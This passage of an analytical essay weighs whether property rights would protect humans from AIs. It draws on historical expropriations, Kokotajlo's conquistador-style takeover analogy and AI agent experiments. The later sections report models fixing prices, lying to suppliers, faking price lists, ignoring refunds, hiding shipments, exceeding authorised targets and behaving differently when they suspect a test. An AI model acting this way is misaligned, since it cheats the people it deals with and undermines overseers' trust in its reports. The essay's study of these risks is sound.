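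This example treats power as fixed. Assadi could reasonably object that its most important omission is that newer AIs keep overtaking older ones. The AI with 30 units today might have the equivalent of 5 in a few years. That prospect would give it a reason to want a rule that protects the weak, but only if it expected other AIs to remember how it had treated humans and apply the same rule to it.

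### AIs that can read one another's minds

If AIs could prove their intentions to one another, they might agree to rob only humans. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is likely. AIs might inspect one another's minds for honesty, redesign themselves to make such checks easier, or jointly build a third AI that both sides trusted. Humans could not take part, because they could not tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them.

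Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, described how copies of a brain emulation, or em, might act together without needing any law. Someone could save a copy of an em, test its loyalties thoroughly and then make as many more copies as they needed. Each copy would work for a short time before a fresh one replaced it, so experience would not have time to change its values. Two rival groups could enforce a treaty through joint inspection teams made up of copies from both sides, in which every member could raise the alarm.

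Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that property rights, contracts and trade could deliver most of the same benefits using few resources. Assadi doubts that the benefits would be complete in any case. Even perfectly rational parties can fail to agree, because each has reasons to hide its true strength and neither can bind its future self. Reading each other's code would help only if they could understand it, and Assadi describes neural networks as opaque even to themselves. If two AIs jointly built a third AI (a "treaty bot", in Assadi's term) to enforce a deal, the more capable one might hide a back door in it that the other might be unable to find.

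Assadi expects AIs to be better than people at making deals, but not perfect. Whether that imperfection is enough to protect humans depends on how much humans own. If they own 1 per cent of all wealth, each AI must be more than 99 per cent sure that joining the robbery won't lead to its own ruin before it is worth taking part. If they own half, each AI need only be more than 50 per cent sure. Better mind-reading therefore makes the period before humans' share is diluted more dangerous, but it would have to become extremely reliable to threaten people who owned only a very small share.

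### One AI, or very few

An AI with no rivals would not need to worry about precedents. Assadi accepts this and says property rights would not be much of a solution if one system could do everything it needed by itself.

Assadi thinks this is unlikely because it would probably require AI to improve its own software extremely quickly. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth have modelled this process using r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Assadi thinks there may be about an even chance that r has been above 1 in recent years. But AI companies were also adding chips and data during that time, and a sudden burst of self-improvement would have to happen without more of either. In January 2026 he put the chance of such a burst at 5 to 10 per cent.

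There may also be fewer separate AIs than there seem to be. Yudkowsky and Soares count copies as a single AI if they all work toward the same end. By that definition, a million copies of one company's model might be one agent, with no reason to fear one another. *might law save us from uncaring ai* points out that three agents with half of the world's power could organise a takeover much more easily than millions could. Since only a few companies train the most capable models, Assadi's argument holds only if those models, or their copies, develop interests of their own.

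The argument also depends on AIs joining the economy gradually, which Assadi expects because their skills are so uneven. When he wrote the essay, the best models could solve competition-level programming problems but struggled to book a flight. He therefore expects AIs to work alongside people for a while and come to depend on the same property system. He compares the result to Amazon and a man selling ice cream on a beach. The man may never understand Amazon's contracts or software, but Amazon doesn't take his ice cream. Assadi thinks this is because both have operated under the same laws from the start. He also thinks the worst expropriations in history have tended to involve groups that did not share a legal system.

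The evidence for a long transition has weakened since January, when Assadi wrote that AI was not ready to replace even junior programmers. By the autumn, the best models could do work that takes a skilled person a week. Their skills are still uneven, so people and AIs may well work together for some years. But working together gives AIs a stake in the property system only if they can own something, which the law doesn't yet allow.

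Assadi puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10 per cent if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. In either case, he expects AIs to end up with most of the world's property, and some people to lose theirs in future wars and revolutions.

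## What happened when stronger groups met weaker owners?

Assadi partly bases his argument for AI property rights on history. On AXRP, he said that stronger peoples have rarely taken everything a weaker people owned, and that when they did, it often made little economic sense. Filan replied that conquest very often led to some expropriation, or at least to slavery. But Filan wasn't sure how common total expropriation had been, and Assadi accepted that taking a large part of a people's land could be economically rational, though he didn't call it just.

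Ruth and Daniel would be ruined well before they lost everything, so it matters how much weaker owners kept and for how long. Six cases give some idea of this. They differ in four conditions that might protect an owner: whether the stronger side wanted people's labour or their land, whether both sides lived under one law, whether the weaker side had leaders who could make agreements, and whether the stronger side punished its own members for breaking them. The cases aren't a random sample, and Assadi cites five of them.

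### Conquerors who wanted taxes

The Mongols conquered northern China between 1211 and 1234. According to the official history of the Yuan dynasty, a courtier told the Great Khan Ögedei that the Chinese were useless and that it would be better to get rid of them and let their fields become pasture. Yelü Chucai, a former official of the dynasty the Mongols were overthrowing, answered that taxes could bring in about 20 tonnes of silver, 80,000 lengths of silk and more than 400,000 measures of grain a year. Ögedei let him try in 1230. The taxes arrived the next year, and Ögedei put him in charge of the administration.

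Assadi uses this story as evidence that taxing people brings in more than clearing them off their land. The story fits the condition for choosing between taxing and stealing, since pasture would have yielded less each year than the farmers did. But the history's account of Yelü Chucai's life draws on an epitaph written to praise him, so it may exaggerate how close the Mongols came to clearing the land.

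The taxes didn't stay moderate either. By 1238 the silver quota had more than doubled, and the next year a merchant named Abd al-Rahman won the right to collect the taxes by promising to double the quota again. Northern China had more than eight million registered households in 1207 and fewer than two million in the mid-1230s. War, famine and flight explain much of the fall, but many of the missing people were still alive and had dropped out of the registers because Mongol commanders had seized them as slaves or dependants.

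In Mexico, Hernán Cortés and his native allies captured the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1521. The Spaniards were few and at first did not speak the local languages, so they mostly worked through native nobles and took over the existing system of tribute. The Crown rewarded conquerors with *encomiendas*, which gave them rights to the tribute and labour of particular native towns but did not legally include the land.

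Some nobles did well out of the Spanish conquest. In 1526 Cortés granted the town of Tacuba and its tribute to Isabel, a daughter of the emperor Moctezuma, and another branch of the family later became counts in Spain. The Spanish Crown had already absorbed leading families from Muslim Granada in much the same way. Assadi argues that the Spanish did this because it was easier to run the country through people whom everyone already obeyed. The city of Tlaxcala, which had supplied many of Cortés's soldiers, kept its own council and much of its land.

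Most people in Mexico fared far worse. Epidemics, made deadlier by overwork and hunger, killed perhaps nine-tenths of the population of central Mexico within a century, although historians disagree widely about how many people lived there before. The conquerors at first wanted labour, but they came to want land as the labourers died, and Spanish estates spread over the emptied land through royal grants, purchases and encroachment.

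The Crown did try to control its own colonists. In 1542 it banned the enslavement of native people and tried to stop Spaniards from passing encomiendas to their heirs. Colonists in Peru rebelled and killed the viceroy, and the official sent to Mexico suspended the inheritance rule to avoid a revolt there. From 1592 native people in Mexico could bring cases to a special court, which they funded through a small household levy. Towns used it to defend their fields, and some still owned land when Spanish rule ended in 1821.

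The British in India also preferred to collect taxes. In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave the East India Company, a British trading firm with its own army, the right to collect them in Bengal. Famine struck five years later and may have killed millions. In 1772 Warren Hastings, the Company's governor, reported that it had still collected more in 1771 than in 1768 because its officials had kept the revenue up by force. The Company left Bengal's farmers on their land but took what many of them needed to survive, whereas Olson's stationary bandit would have let his subjects recover.

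India's princes were much safer. Between 1848 and 1856 the Company annexed several states on the grounds that a ruler had left no natural heir or had governed badly. Resentment of these annexations contributed to the rebellion of 1857, in which most of the remaining princes stayed loyal or neutral. The British Crown then took over from the Company and promised to respect the princes' rights. It largely did, partly because only about 1,000 senior officials were governing some 300 million people and needed the princes' help. When the British left in 1947, more than 550 princely states still covered about two-fifths of the subcontinent.

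Assadi points out that some royal houses from before British rule kept their lands until 1948. In that year the Indian army occupied Hyderabad, the richest princely state. Its ruler lost his government but kept a large private fortune and a state pension. India's 1950 constitution guaranteed such pensions to former princes, but Parliament abolished them by amendment in 1971. Like the British aristocracy, the princes lost a good deal to an elected legislature that no longer needed them.

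### Settlers who wanted land

The British settled Tasmania in 1803, and for the first decade or so they kept mostly to two river estuaries. Then sheep farming spread, and the colonists wanted grassland. *Estimating early contact-era populations for lutruwita (Tasmania)* (Byard and Maxwell-Stewart, 2024) explains that much of this grassland existed because generations of Aboriginal Tasmanians had carefully burned it to feed more kangaroos and other large marsupials. The Crown took the land, granted it to free settlers with money to invest, and supplied them with cheap convict labour. At least 73,500 convicts arrived over 50 years, so the settlers had little need for Aboriginal workers.

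The Tasmanians fought back. The government declared martial law in November 1828, and two years later it sent more than 2,200 soldiers, settlers and convicts to sweep the settled districts. The website So That We Remember quotes a historian's estimate that about 1,000 Tasmanians lived in the east of the island when the war began and that colonists killed about 600 of them. Only 260 of these killings are recorded. Byard and Maxwell-Stewart argue that introduced diseases also killed many Tasmanians and made others infertile, and that losing their hunting grounds left people hungry and more likely to fall ill.

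Between 1830 and 1842 a colonial agent, George Augustus Robinson, persuaded most of the survivors to surrender, and the government exiled them to small islands and eventually to a mission on Flinders Island. The Tasmanians had lost all of Tasmania within about 40 years of the British arrival. Only 47 were left at the mission when the government closed it in 1847. Estimates of the population before the British came range from 800 to 20,000, and Byard and Maxwell-Stewart think the higher figures more likely. Other Tasmanians had families with sealers on the offshore islands, and their descendants live in Tasmania today.

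Assadi considers this the clearest case in which taking everything was economically rational. He attributes it to an enormous gap in technology and to the Tasmanians' lack of a government to negotiate with. Both explanations are doubtful. He compares the Tasmanians to people of half a million years ago, but they had produced the best pasture on the island, which people that backward could hardly have done. And Robinson did negotiate with them. In 1846 exiles on Flinders Island petitioned Queen Victoria, saying they had given up their country under an agreement with him and the governor and had kept their side of it. The British had already granted the best land to settlers by the time they sought terms, so a Tasmanian government might not have changed much.

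The colony's governors told settlers to leave the Tasmanians alone. *From Terror to Genocide* (2008) cites warnings from 1810 and 1817, but mentions only one conviction that might count as enforcing them. In 1824 a court convicted William Tibbs of manslaughter for killing a black man. Tibbs later went free, and the historian James Boyce has argued that the victim was probably a sailor from a visiting ship rather than a Tasmanian.

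The Cherokee, who lived in the south-eastern United States, had almost everything the Tasmanians supposedly lacked. President Thomas Jefferson wanted them to give up hunting for modern farming. According to Assadi, they would then need perhaps a tenth of their land, and the United States could have the rest. Assadi describes the plan as a "semi-coerced sale" in return for ploughs, training and secure borders. In 1803 Jefferson also wrote that he would be glad to see influential Indians run up debts at government trading posts, because they would then sell land to pay what they owed.

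Many Cherokee did become farmers. They developed their own script, adopted a written constitution in 1827 and published a newspaper. They had already signed away most of their territory, and Georgia wanted what remained within its borders. After prospectors found gold there, the state extended its laws over Cherokee land, barred Cherokee from testifying against white people and gave the land to white citizens by lottery.

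In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but President Andrew Jackson's government, which favoured removal, did nothing to stop the state. Three years later a small group of Cherokee signed a treaty giving up all their land in the east for $5 million and territory west of the Mississippi. The elected Cherokee government rejected the treaty, but the US Senate approved it by a single vote. The army rounded up those who had stayed, and about 16,000 people went west. A common estimate is that 4,000 died.

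Assadi thinks removal was irrational as well as wrong, because other tribes learned from it that they couldn't trust the United States, which made later wars worse. This argument has some merit, but the war with the Seminoles of Florida is not good evidence that broken promises to the Cherokee had this effect, because the Seminoles were resisting their own removal. That war lasted from 1835 to 1842, cost the government at least $30 million, and killed about 1,500 of its soldiers.

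More importantly, the Georgians who won farms in the lottery bore almost none of these costs, which fell on taxpayers and soldiers elsewhere. Removal could therefore greatly benefit the people who pushed for it even if the country lost by it. Assadi said on AXRP that the United States should have policed the settlers on Cherokee land, much as he hopes AIs would police one another. Filan answered that it would have been hard for the United States to police its own president.

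### Losing land through legal procedure

In an 1835 treaty, the United States promised the Cherokee that their new territory would never become part of a state without their consent. The territory became part of Oklahoma in 1907. By then the government had broken up most of the land through allotment, a policy it applied to tribes across the country.

Congress made allotment of tribal land general policy in 1887, though it dealt with the Cherokee and some other tribes in later laws. Tribes had mostly held their land in common. Officials divided each reservation into private plots, typically 160 acres for the head of a family, and opened the rest to white settlers. The government held each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the owner could neither sell it nor lose it for unpaid tax. After that it was ordinary private property. From 1906 officials could end the trust early for owners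 they judged competent, and some did so without the owner's request. Many owners then sold because they were poor or had been deceived, and others lost their plots when they couldn't pay the tax.

Native Americans held about 138 million acres in 1887 and 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended the allotment policy. Roughly 60 million acres went to the government as surplus or in related sales. Another 27 million went first to individual Native owners, who then lost them. Native landholding shrank by an average of 2.2 per cent a year over the 47 years.

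Most of these transfers were lawful. In 1903 the Supreme Court held that Congress could override its own treaties with tribes and dispose of their land without their consent. Some of allotment's supporters believed that private property would make Native Americans prosperous, and the 1887 act made people who accepted plots US citizens. This counts against the idea that owners are safe once they share a legal system with stronger neighbours, because the shared system turned land that nobody could sell into land that owners could lose through debt, tax or a bad contract.

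### The Osage and their guardians

The Osage of Oklahoma came much closer to the life that optimists imagine for humans after AI. They bargained well over allotment, partly because they were the last tribe to face it. According to the legal database HeinOnline, Osage leaders were in an unusually strong position because the government badly wanted their land for settlers in the new state. Under the 1906 act, families received plots on the surface, but the tribe kept the oil, gas and minerals below in common. Everyone on the tribal roll received a "headright", a share of the income from them.

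By 1923 the Osage reservation had 8,579 oil wells bringing in $27 million a year, according to the Osage Nation's *Reign of Terror*. Each person's yearly payment rose from $10.50 in 1880 to $12,400 after the oil boom, according to a Department of Justice report. The Osage had become rentiers who did not have to drill or run the wells, and they were among the richest people in North America.

Richardson's *Terror on the Osage Reservation* recounts that a 1921 law required Osage people to show that they could manage their money. Those who couldn't satisfy officials were assigned guardians, usually local white lawyers or businessmen. According to the Tenth Circuit's *Hickey v. United States* (1933), a court declared Adair Hickey incompetent in May 1921, and for more than three years the government paid all his oil income to his guardian.

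Some guardians were honest, but others sold their wards goods at three or four times the normal price, lent the wards' own money back to them, or took payments from car dealers for bringing in customers. In 1923 an investigator attended a hearing about Martha Axe Roberts, a Shawnee woman who had inherited one and a half headrights from her Osage husband, which together paid at least $15,000 a year. Her guardian told her she had no money, and sometimes gave her $1.50 and called it a loan. He took her car and furniture and warned the public in a newspaper not to give her credit. Her baby fell ill and died without proper food or medical care. The Osage Nation says only about two dozen guardians ever faced charges, and that they settled out of court.

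This was predation, since a guardian could take something every quarter while the ward lived. But headrights could be inherited, which gave some people a reason to kill. Suppose a guardian stole $4,000 a year from a headright worth $12,400. He would lose that income if the ward died, but a husband who inherited the headright would get all $12,400. The oil income didn't depend on the Osage owner being alive, whereas the Mongols would have lost their tax revenue if they had killed the farmers. *How Marriage and Murder Were Used to Steal Osage Oil Riches* (Schilling, 2023) notes that white spouses and guardians often stood to gain most from a death.

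Richardson puts the number of killings at nearly 60, and the Osage Nation gives estimates from 25 to well into the hundreds. The range is wide because doctors and coroners recorded poisonings as suicides or deaths from drinking, and bribed officials failed to investigate. In the best-known case, the rancher William Hale plotted to kill his nephew's Osage wife, Mollie Burkhart, and her family so that their headrights would pass to his nephew. Mollie survived, but several of her relatives died. When local courts did nothing, the Osage asked the federal Bureau of Investigation for help, and its agents built the case that eventually sent Hale to prison.

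The U.S. Congress' *An Act To amend the Act of Congress of March 3, 1921* (1925) ordered guardians to return whatever they held from payments above $4,000 a year for an adult, and Hickey's guardian did so. The act also barred convicted killers from inheriting from their Osage victims, but this had little effect while most killings went unsolved. It let only heirs of Indian blood inherit from Osage people with at least half Indian ancestry, but exempted people already married to an Osage.

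Outsiders could still inherit some headrights until 1978, and the Osage Minerals Council (2021) believes that about 26 per cent now belong to non-Osage people and institutions. The Department of the Interior's *United States and Osage Tribe Announce $380 Million Settlement* describes a 2011 deal to compensate the tribe for losses to its trust funds. Although guardians could cheat families out of their payments, the Osage still kept far more than most tribes did under allotment because no single family could sell the oilfield.

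### Which conditions protected owners

| Case | What the stronger side wanted | One law for both? | Leaders able to make agreements? | Did the strong punish their own? | What the weaker side kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern China under the Mongols | Taxes and labour | No | Few after the conquest | Rarely | Much of the farmland, under heavy taxes |
| Mexico after 1521 | Labour, later land | One Crown, separate courts | Yes | Sometimes | Some nobles and towns kept land for centuries |
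| Princely states of India | Revenue and order | No, but there were treaties | Yes | Mostly, after 1858 | Thrones and estates until after 1947 |
| Tasmania | Land | In name only | Disputed | Hardly ever | Nothing |
| Cherokee | Land | Georgia imposed its own | Yes | No | $5 million and western land, later allotted |
| Osage | Oil income | Yes, but with guardians | Yes | Late | About three quarters of headrights |

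What happened to the owners depended most on what the stronger side wanted. Where it wanted taxes or labour, most people stayed on their land at first, though they often suffered badly. Where settlers wanted the land itself, they removed the owners. Leaders who could negotiate seem to have affected the terms on which their people lost land more than whether they lost it. The Cherokee and the Tasmanians both lost their homelands, but the Cherokee received money and other land in exchange.

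Sharing a legal system with the stronger group helped weaker owners less than Assadi's argument would suggest. The Osage shared one with the people who robbed them, while India's princes, who mostly had their own laws, kept their property for generations. Equal legal standing may matter more. The Cherokee couldn't testify against white people in Georgia, and many Osage couldn't spend their own money without a guardian's permission. Humans might be in a similar position if a court one day decided, perhaps correctly, that they were no longer competent to deal with AI firms.

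Punishing one's own side was the rarest of the four conditions. Governors in Tasmania and judges in Washington told settlers to stop but did not enforce their orders. The federal government did act for the Osage, though only after years of killings. One reason may be that individual settlers and guardians kept what they took, while any war or scandal that followed hurt their whole society.

Six cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, especially as the conditions tend to occur together. For example, conquerors who needed people's labour also had more reason to make deals with their leaders and to restrain anyone who harmed them.

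### How small forces took over large empires

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI, uses the Spanish and Portuguese conquests to argue that an AI might need only a modest advantage to take control (*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, 2020). Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men to attack an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about 1,000 European soldiers, had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513, sometimes against enemies who had more cannons than he did.

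The stronger groups succeeded largely by recruiting local people. By the final attack on Tenochtitlan, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, many of whom hated Aztec rule. Kokotajlo's *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings allies for the next battle. An AI might similarly begin by advising one human faction against another.

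Readers objected that smallpox was responsible for much of the conquerors' success. Kokotajlo replied that it struck Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and that disease played no part in Afonso's victories. He also accepted that disease mattered much more later, when it left too few native people to compete with European settlers. This later depopulation is more important for property than for conquest, because it opened so much of Mexico's land to Spanish estates. It's also hard to know how much luck was involved. Kokotajlo says perhaps six to a dozen other expeditions wandered around the Americas, found little and starved.

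Kokotajlo and Assadi can both be right, since Kokotajlo is explaining who came to rule and Assadi what the rulers took. Still, the conquests are evidence against the idea that rivalry among AIs would protect humans. The conquistadors were bitterly divided. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him, and Pizarro's men later fought a civil war. Local rulers failed to exploit these quarrels, while the Spaniards exploited local ones very well. Tlaxcala's choice to ally with the Spaniards was understandable, and its people did better than most of their neighbours, but the Spaniards broke treaties with their allies once they no longer needed the allies' armies.

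### How far the cases carry over to AI

Every people in these cases was as intelligent as its conquerors. The Cherokee learned American law well enough to win in the Supreme Court, and the people of India eventually organised and forced the British out. A weaker people could copy a stronger one's weapons, schools and political methods and recover some of what it had lost. Humans who fell behind AI might never catch up unless they could upgrade themselves, so recovery would probably be harder for them than it was for these peoples.

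The conquerors also usually needed the people they conquered. There were too few Mongols to farm northern China and too few Spaniards to work Mexico's fields. AI systems could add to their own workforce by copying themselves and building robots, much as Tasmania's settlers could send for more convicts. If human work lost its value, the empires that taxed conquered people would be poor guides to the future. Tasmania would be a better guide wherever AIs wanted the land people live on, and the Osage case would be a better guide wherever people lived on income that didn't depend on their work.

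Other differences favour humans. Assadi attributes the worst expropriations partly to racism and to a desire for land that was not very sensitive to its cost, and AIs need not share either. Above all, humans will have built the AIs and written the laws the AIs start out under, which no people in these cases had done for its conquerors, and humans will start out owning nearly everything. But a strong starting position may not last. The Osage got their best terms in 1906, when the government still needed their agreement, and by 1921 Congress was deciding which of them could handle their own money.

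## Do today's AI systems exploit weaker parties?

The Osage guardians could steal partly because their wards had no practical way to check the accounts. Many people may soon depend on AI systems whose work they can't check either, since these systems can already bargain, buy goods and run simulated businesses. If one of them cost Daniel £1,000, it would matter who ended up with the money. A swindler might be using the system as a tool. A company might have told it to raise profits, and it might have gone further than the company intended. Or the system might be collecting resources for purposes of its own. There is good evidence that AI helps criminals and that it can go too far in serving a client, but much less evidence that it takes things for itself.

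### Bargaining through a weaker agent

In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set up a second-hand market among its staff. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 employees each received a $100 budget and told Claude, in interviews of less than ten minutes, what they wanted to buy or sell and at what prices. An AI agent then negotiated for each employee, who could not step in or approve deals.

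Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two of the markets, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. The employees didn't know this. They later exchanged their goods on the terms reached in one of the all-Opus markets, so nobody lost money by having the weaker agent. That market produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

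For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more on average as a seller than a Haiku agent did, and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences were about a fifth of the $12 median price. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, while Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference.

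Participants then rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant the deal favoured neither side. Deals by Opus agents scored 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people represented by Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance.

A loss that people don't notice is harder to stop. People have to know that an AI is taking too much before they can complain, sue or threaten to leave, and the threat to leave is what restrains some of the AIs in Thompson's model. Suppose a weak agent cost Ruth and Daniel an extra £2 on each of 100 purchases a month. They would lose £48,000 over twenty years, more than half the value of their fund. No single purchase would look wrong, so they would see little reason to pay for a better agent.

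The Opus users still weren't predators, because both sides agreed to every deal. Someone who sells a bike for $38 gains if she would have accepted $20. Second-hand goods also have no list price, so $38 and $65 might both be fair. A weak agent would cost its user less in a supermarket, where everyone pays the shelf price.

Anthropic calls the experiment a pilot with volunteers. They worked for an AI company, traded with colleagues and spent money their employer had given them. Only 52 finished the survey. Anthropic also warns that the price gap may arise partly because Opus agents found better opportunities, rather than because they bargained better. But the random assignment makes it unlikely that the Opus users were simply better traders. The two models came from the same company and generation, and people could one day face a much wider gap in capability.

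### What AI systems do when told to make money

Project Deal gave its agents little reason to be ruthless. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that studies how AI systems behave when they run businesses, built a harsher test called *Vending-Bench 2*. In it, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year, starting with $500. The model finds suppliers, bargains with them by email, sets prices and handles complaints. Its instructions make its year-end bank balance the only measure of success. In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same spot and can email and trade with one another, but each has its own score.

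Customers can ask for refunds but can't make the operator pay. Claude Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds across six arena runs in July 2026, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money because there was no clear penalty. Thompson's model predicts this treatment for people whose claims are too small to enforce. But refunds would have cost little. Sol finished with about $7,400, the Japanese site TechFeed reports, and its refunds came to about 1.5 per cent of that if they were spread over the same six runs.

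Customers also lose when operators fix prices. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.8 joined a price-fixing agreement and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to start such agreements during five arena runs. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its arena games. In one instance it identified price-fixing as a possible breach of the Sherman Act, an American competition law, but it later made similar proposals.

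The models deceived suppliers too. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure available when it wrote, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda when it told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused. The new supplier matched the invented price. In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as an earlier distributor's prices. Human buyers also bluff about rival offers, but few would fake a whole price list. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for, and xAI's Grok 4.7 wrote in its own notes that it should hide duplicate shipments.

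Some of the models' plans for their rivals came close to predation. Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer that depended on it for supplies, so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Andon Labs had seen earlier Claude models use their control of supplies in this way.

### Cartels that fell apart

Agreements between the models often didn't last. Across all its runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces with rivals, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site, describes one case. The models were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15. It then cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight.

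Each member of a cartel is tempted to undercut the others. If three machines each sell 30 bottles a day at $2.15, each makes a profit of $19.50. If one charges a cent less and takes all 90 sales, it makes $57.60. Customers gain when a cartel breaks up this way, and an agreement among AIs to rob humans might break up for similar reasons.

But Assadi's argument also depends on AIs policing one another, and there is less evidence of that. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but chose not to report it because it considered undercutting competitive, not fraudulent. When Opus 5 matched the $2.14 price, Sol asked the simulated management to fine or disqualify Opus 5, though Sol had broken the agreement first. The management answered every report with the same automatic message and never intervened, so the game can't show how AIs would behave under an enforced law.

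### Whether cheating pays

| Model | Average final balance, playing alone | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | No price-fixing, but lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Fixed prices, invented quotes and ignored refund requests |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Fixed prices and lied about paying refunds |
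| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | No price-fixing, but lied to suppliers and rivals and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | No price-fixing, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

In these results from September 2026, Astra earned the most and never lied, so a capable agent evidently doesn't have to cheat to do well in this game. Astra might have earned more if it had cheated.

Opus 4.8 seems to be a counterexample. Andon Labs found that it fixed prices less than earlier Claude models and showed none of their other deceptive or power-seeking behaviour, but it also earned much less. Its honesty was probably not the main reason. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a worthless "membership". It also paid honest suppliers roughly twice as much and often left its machine mostly empty. An operator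 can avoid all these mistakes without lying, but they show that an honest AI agent could still lose Ruth and Daniel's money to a dishonest one.

Why a model behaves well also matters. When Opus 4.8 turned down a dishonest plan, it seemed worried about punishment, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 often gave ethical reasons. Fable 5 lied and fixed prices but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5's limits depended less on how much harm an act would do than on how easily someone would detect it. If so, such a model would behave worse as people became less able to check its work. But this is a guess from one set of tests, and Opus 5.5 has since considered and rejected collusion about thirty times without ever taking part.

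### What a simulation can show

The vending-machine models were all instructed to maximise profit for a client, an imaginary company, and no real customer went without a refund. The results are therefore evidence that the models served their client too zealously, and different instructions might have produced better conduct. TechRepublic mentions another test, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which an explicit instruction not to coerce others reduced the worst behaviour in every model. This is only partly reassuring, because a real company that told its AI to get as much revenue as possible from pensioners would not have to ask it to lie.

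The models also often suspected that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 once reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details of the research paper behind the test, took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and suspected that customer complaints were test questions, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. It placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and came 12th.

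A model that suspects it is being tested might cheat more freely because it thinks nobody will get hurt, or behave better because it thinks someone is watching. As models get better at recognising tests, we will learn less from those tests about how they would treat Daniel.

Developers can reduce at least some overzealous behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test in which models face very hard or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without OpenAI's usual safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time, while Astra never did. But a good result on one test doesn't guarantee good behaviour in another. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family as Astra, was the first GPT model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers. TechFeed points out that Anthropic had described Opus 5 as the least deceptive of its recent models only a few days before the model's vending-machine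 results came out.

### Fraud against older people

Hanson's comparison of humans among AIs to retired people suggests that Daniel is fairly safe now, but fraud against older people makes this look doubtful. Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to internet crime in 2024, 43 per cent more than the year before, according to the FBI's annual report. Many victims never report fraud. Allowing for this, the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, estimated in a 2025 report to Congress that older adults had lost between $10 billion and $80 billion.

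Even the highest estimate is small next to what older people own. Americans aged 70 and over have roughly $50 trillion in wealth, according to Federal Reserve figures. If the whole $80 billion loss had fallen on them, they would have lost 0.16 per cent of it. Losing that share every year would reduce their wealth by about 15 per cent over a century, whereas Native Americans lost an average of 2.2 per cent of their land each year under allotment. So Hanson's claim holds up rather well for retired people as a group, but it is much less comforting for an individual, who can lose their life savings to a single fraud.

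AI could raise these losses by making fraud cheaper. Suppose one call in 2,000 succeeds and brings in £5,000. Each call is then worth £2.50 on average, so a swindler wouldn't pay a person £5 to make it but would pay 10p for an AI system to make it. Many people whom swindlers now ignore would become worth calling. Banks can also use AI to spot suspicious payments, and it isn't clear whether they or the swindlers will gain more.

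Controlled experiments suggest that AI is good at persuading people. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 Americans debate either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When GPT-4 had a few facts about its opponent, such as age, job and politics, it was the more persuasive debater 64 per cent of the time, excluding ties. Without those facts, it did about as well as a person.

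Schoenegger and colleagues tested deception directly in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). People took a quiz while a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who could earn a bonus for succeeding, tried to influence their answers. When the persuaders argued for wrong answers, the AI lowered the quiz takers' accuracy by 15 percentage points and the humans lowered it by 8. People probably guard their savings more carefully than their quiz answers, but today's best models are far more capable than the ones in both studies.

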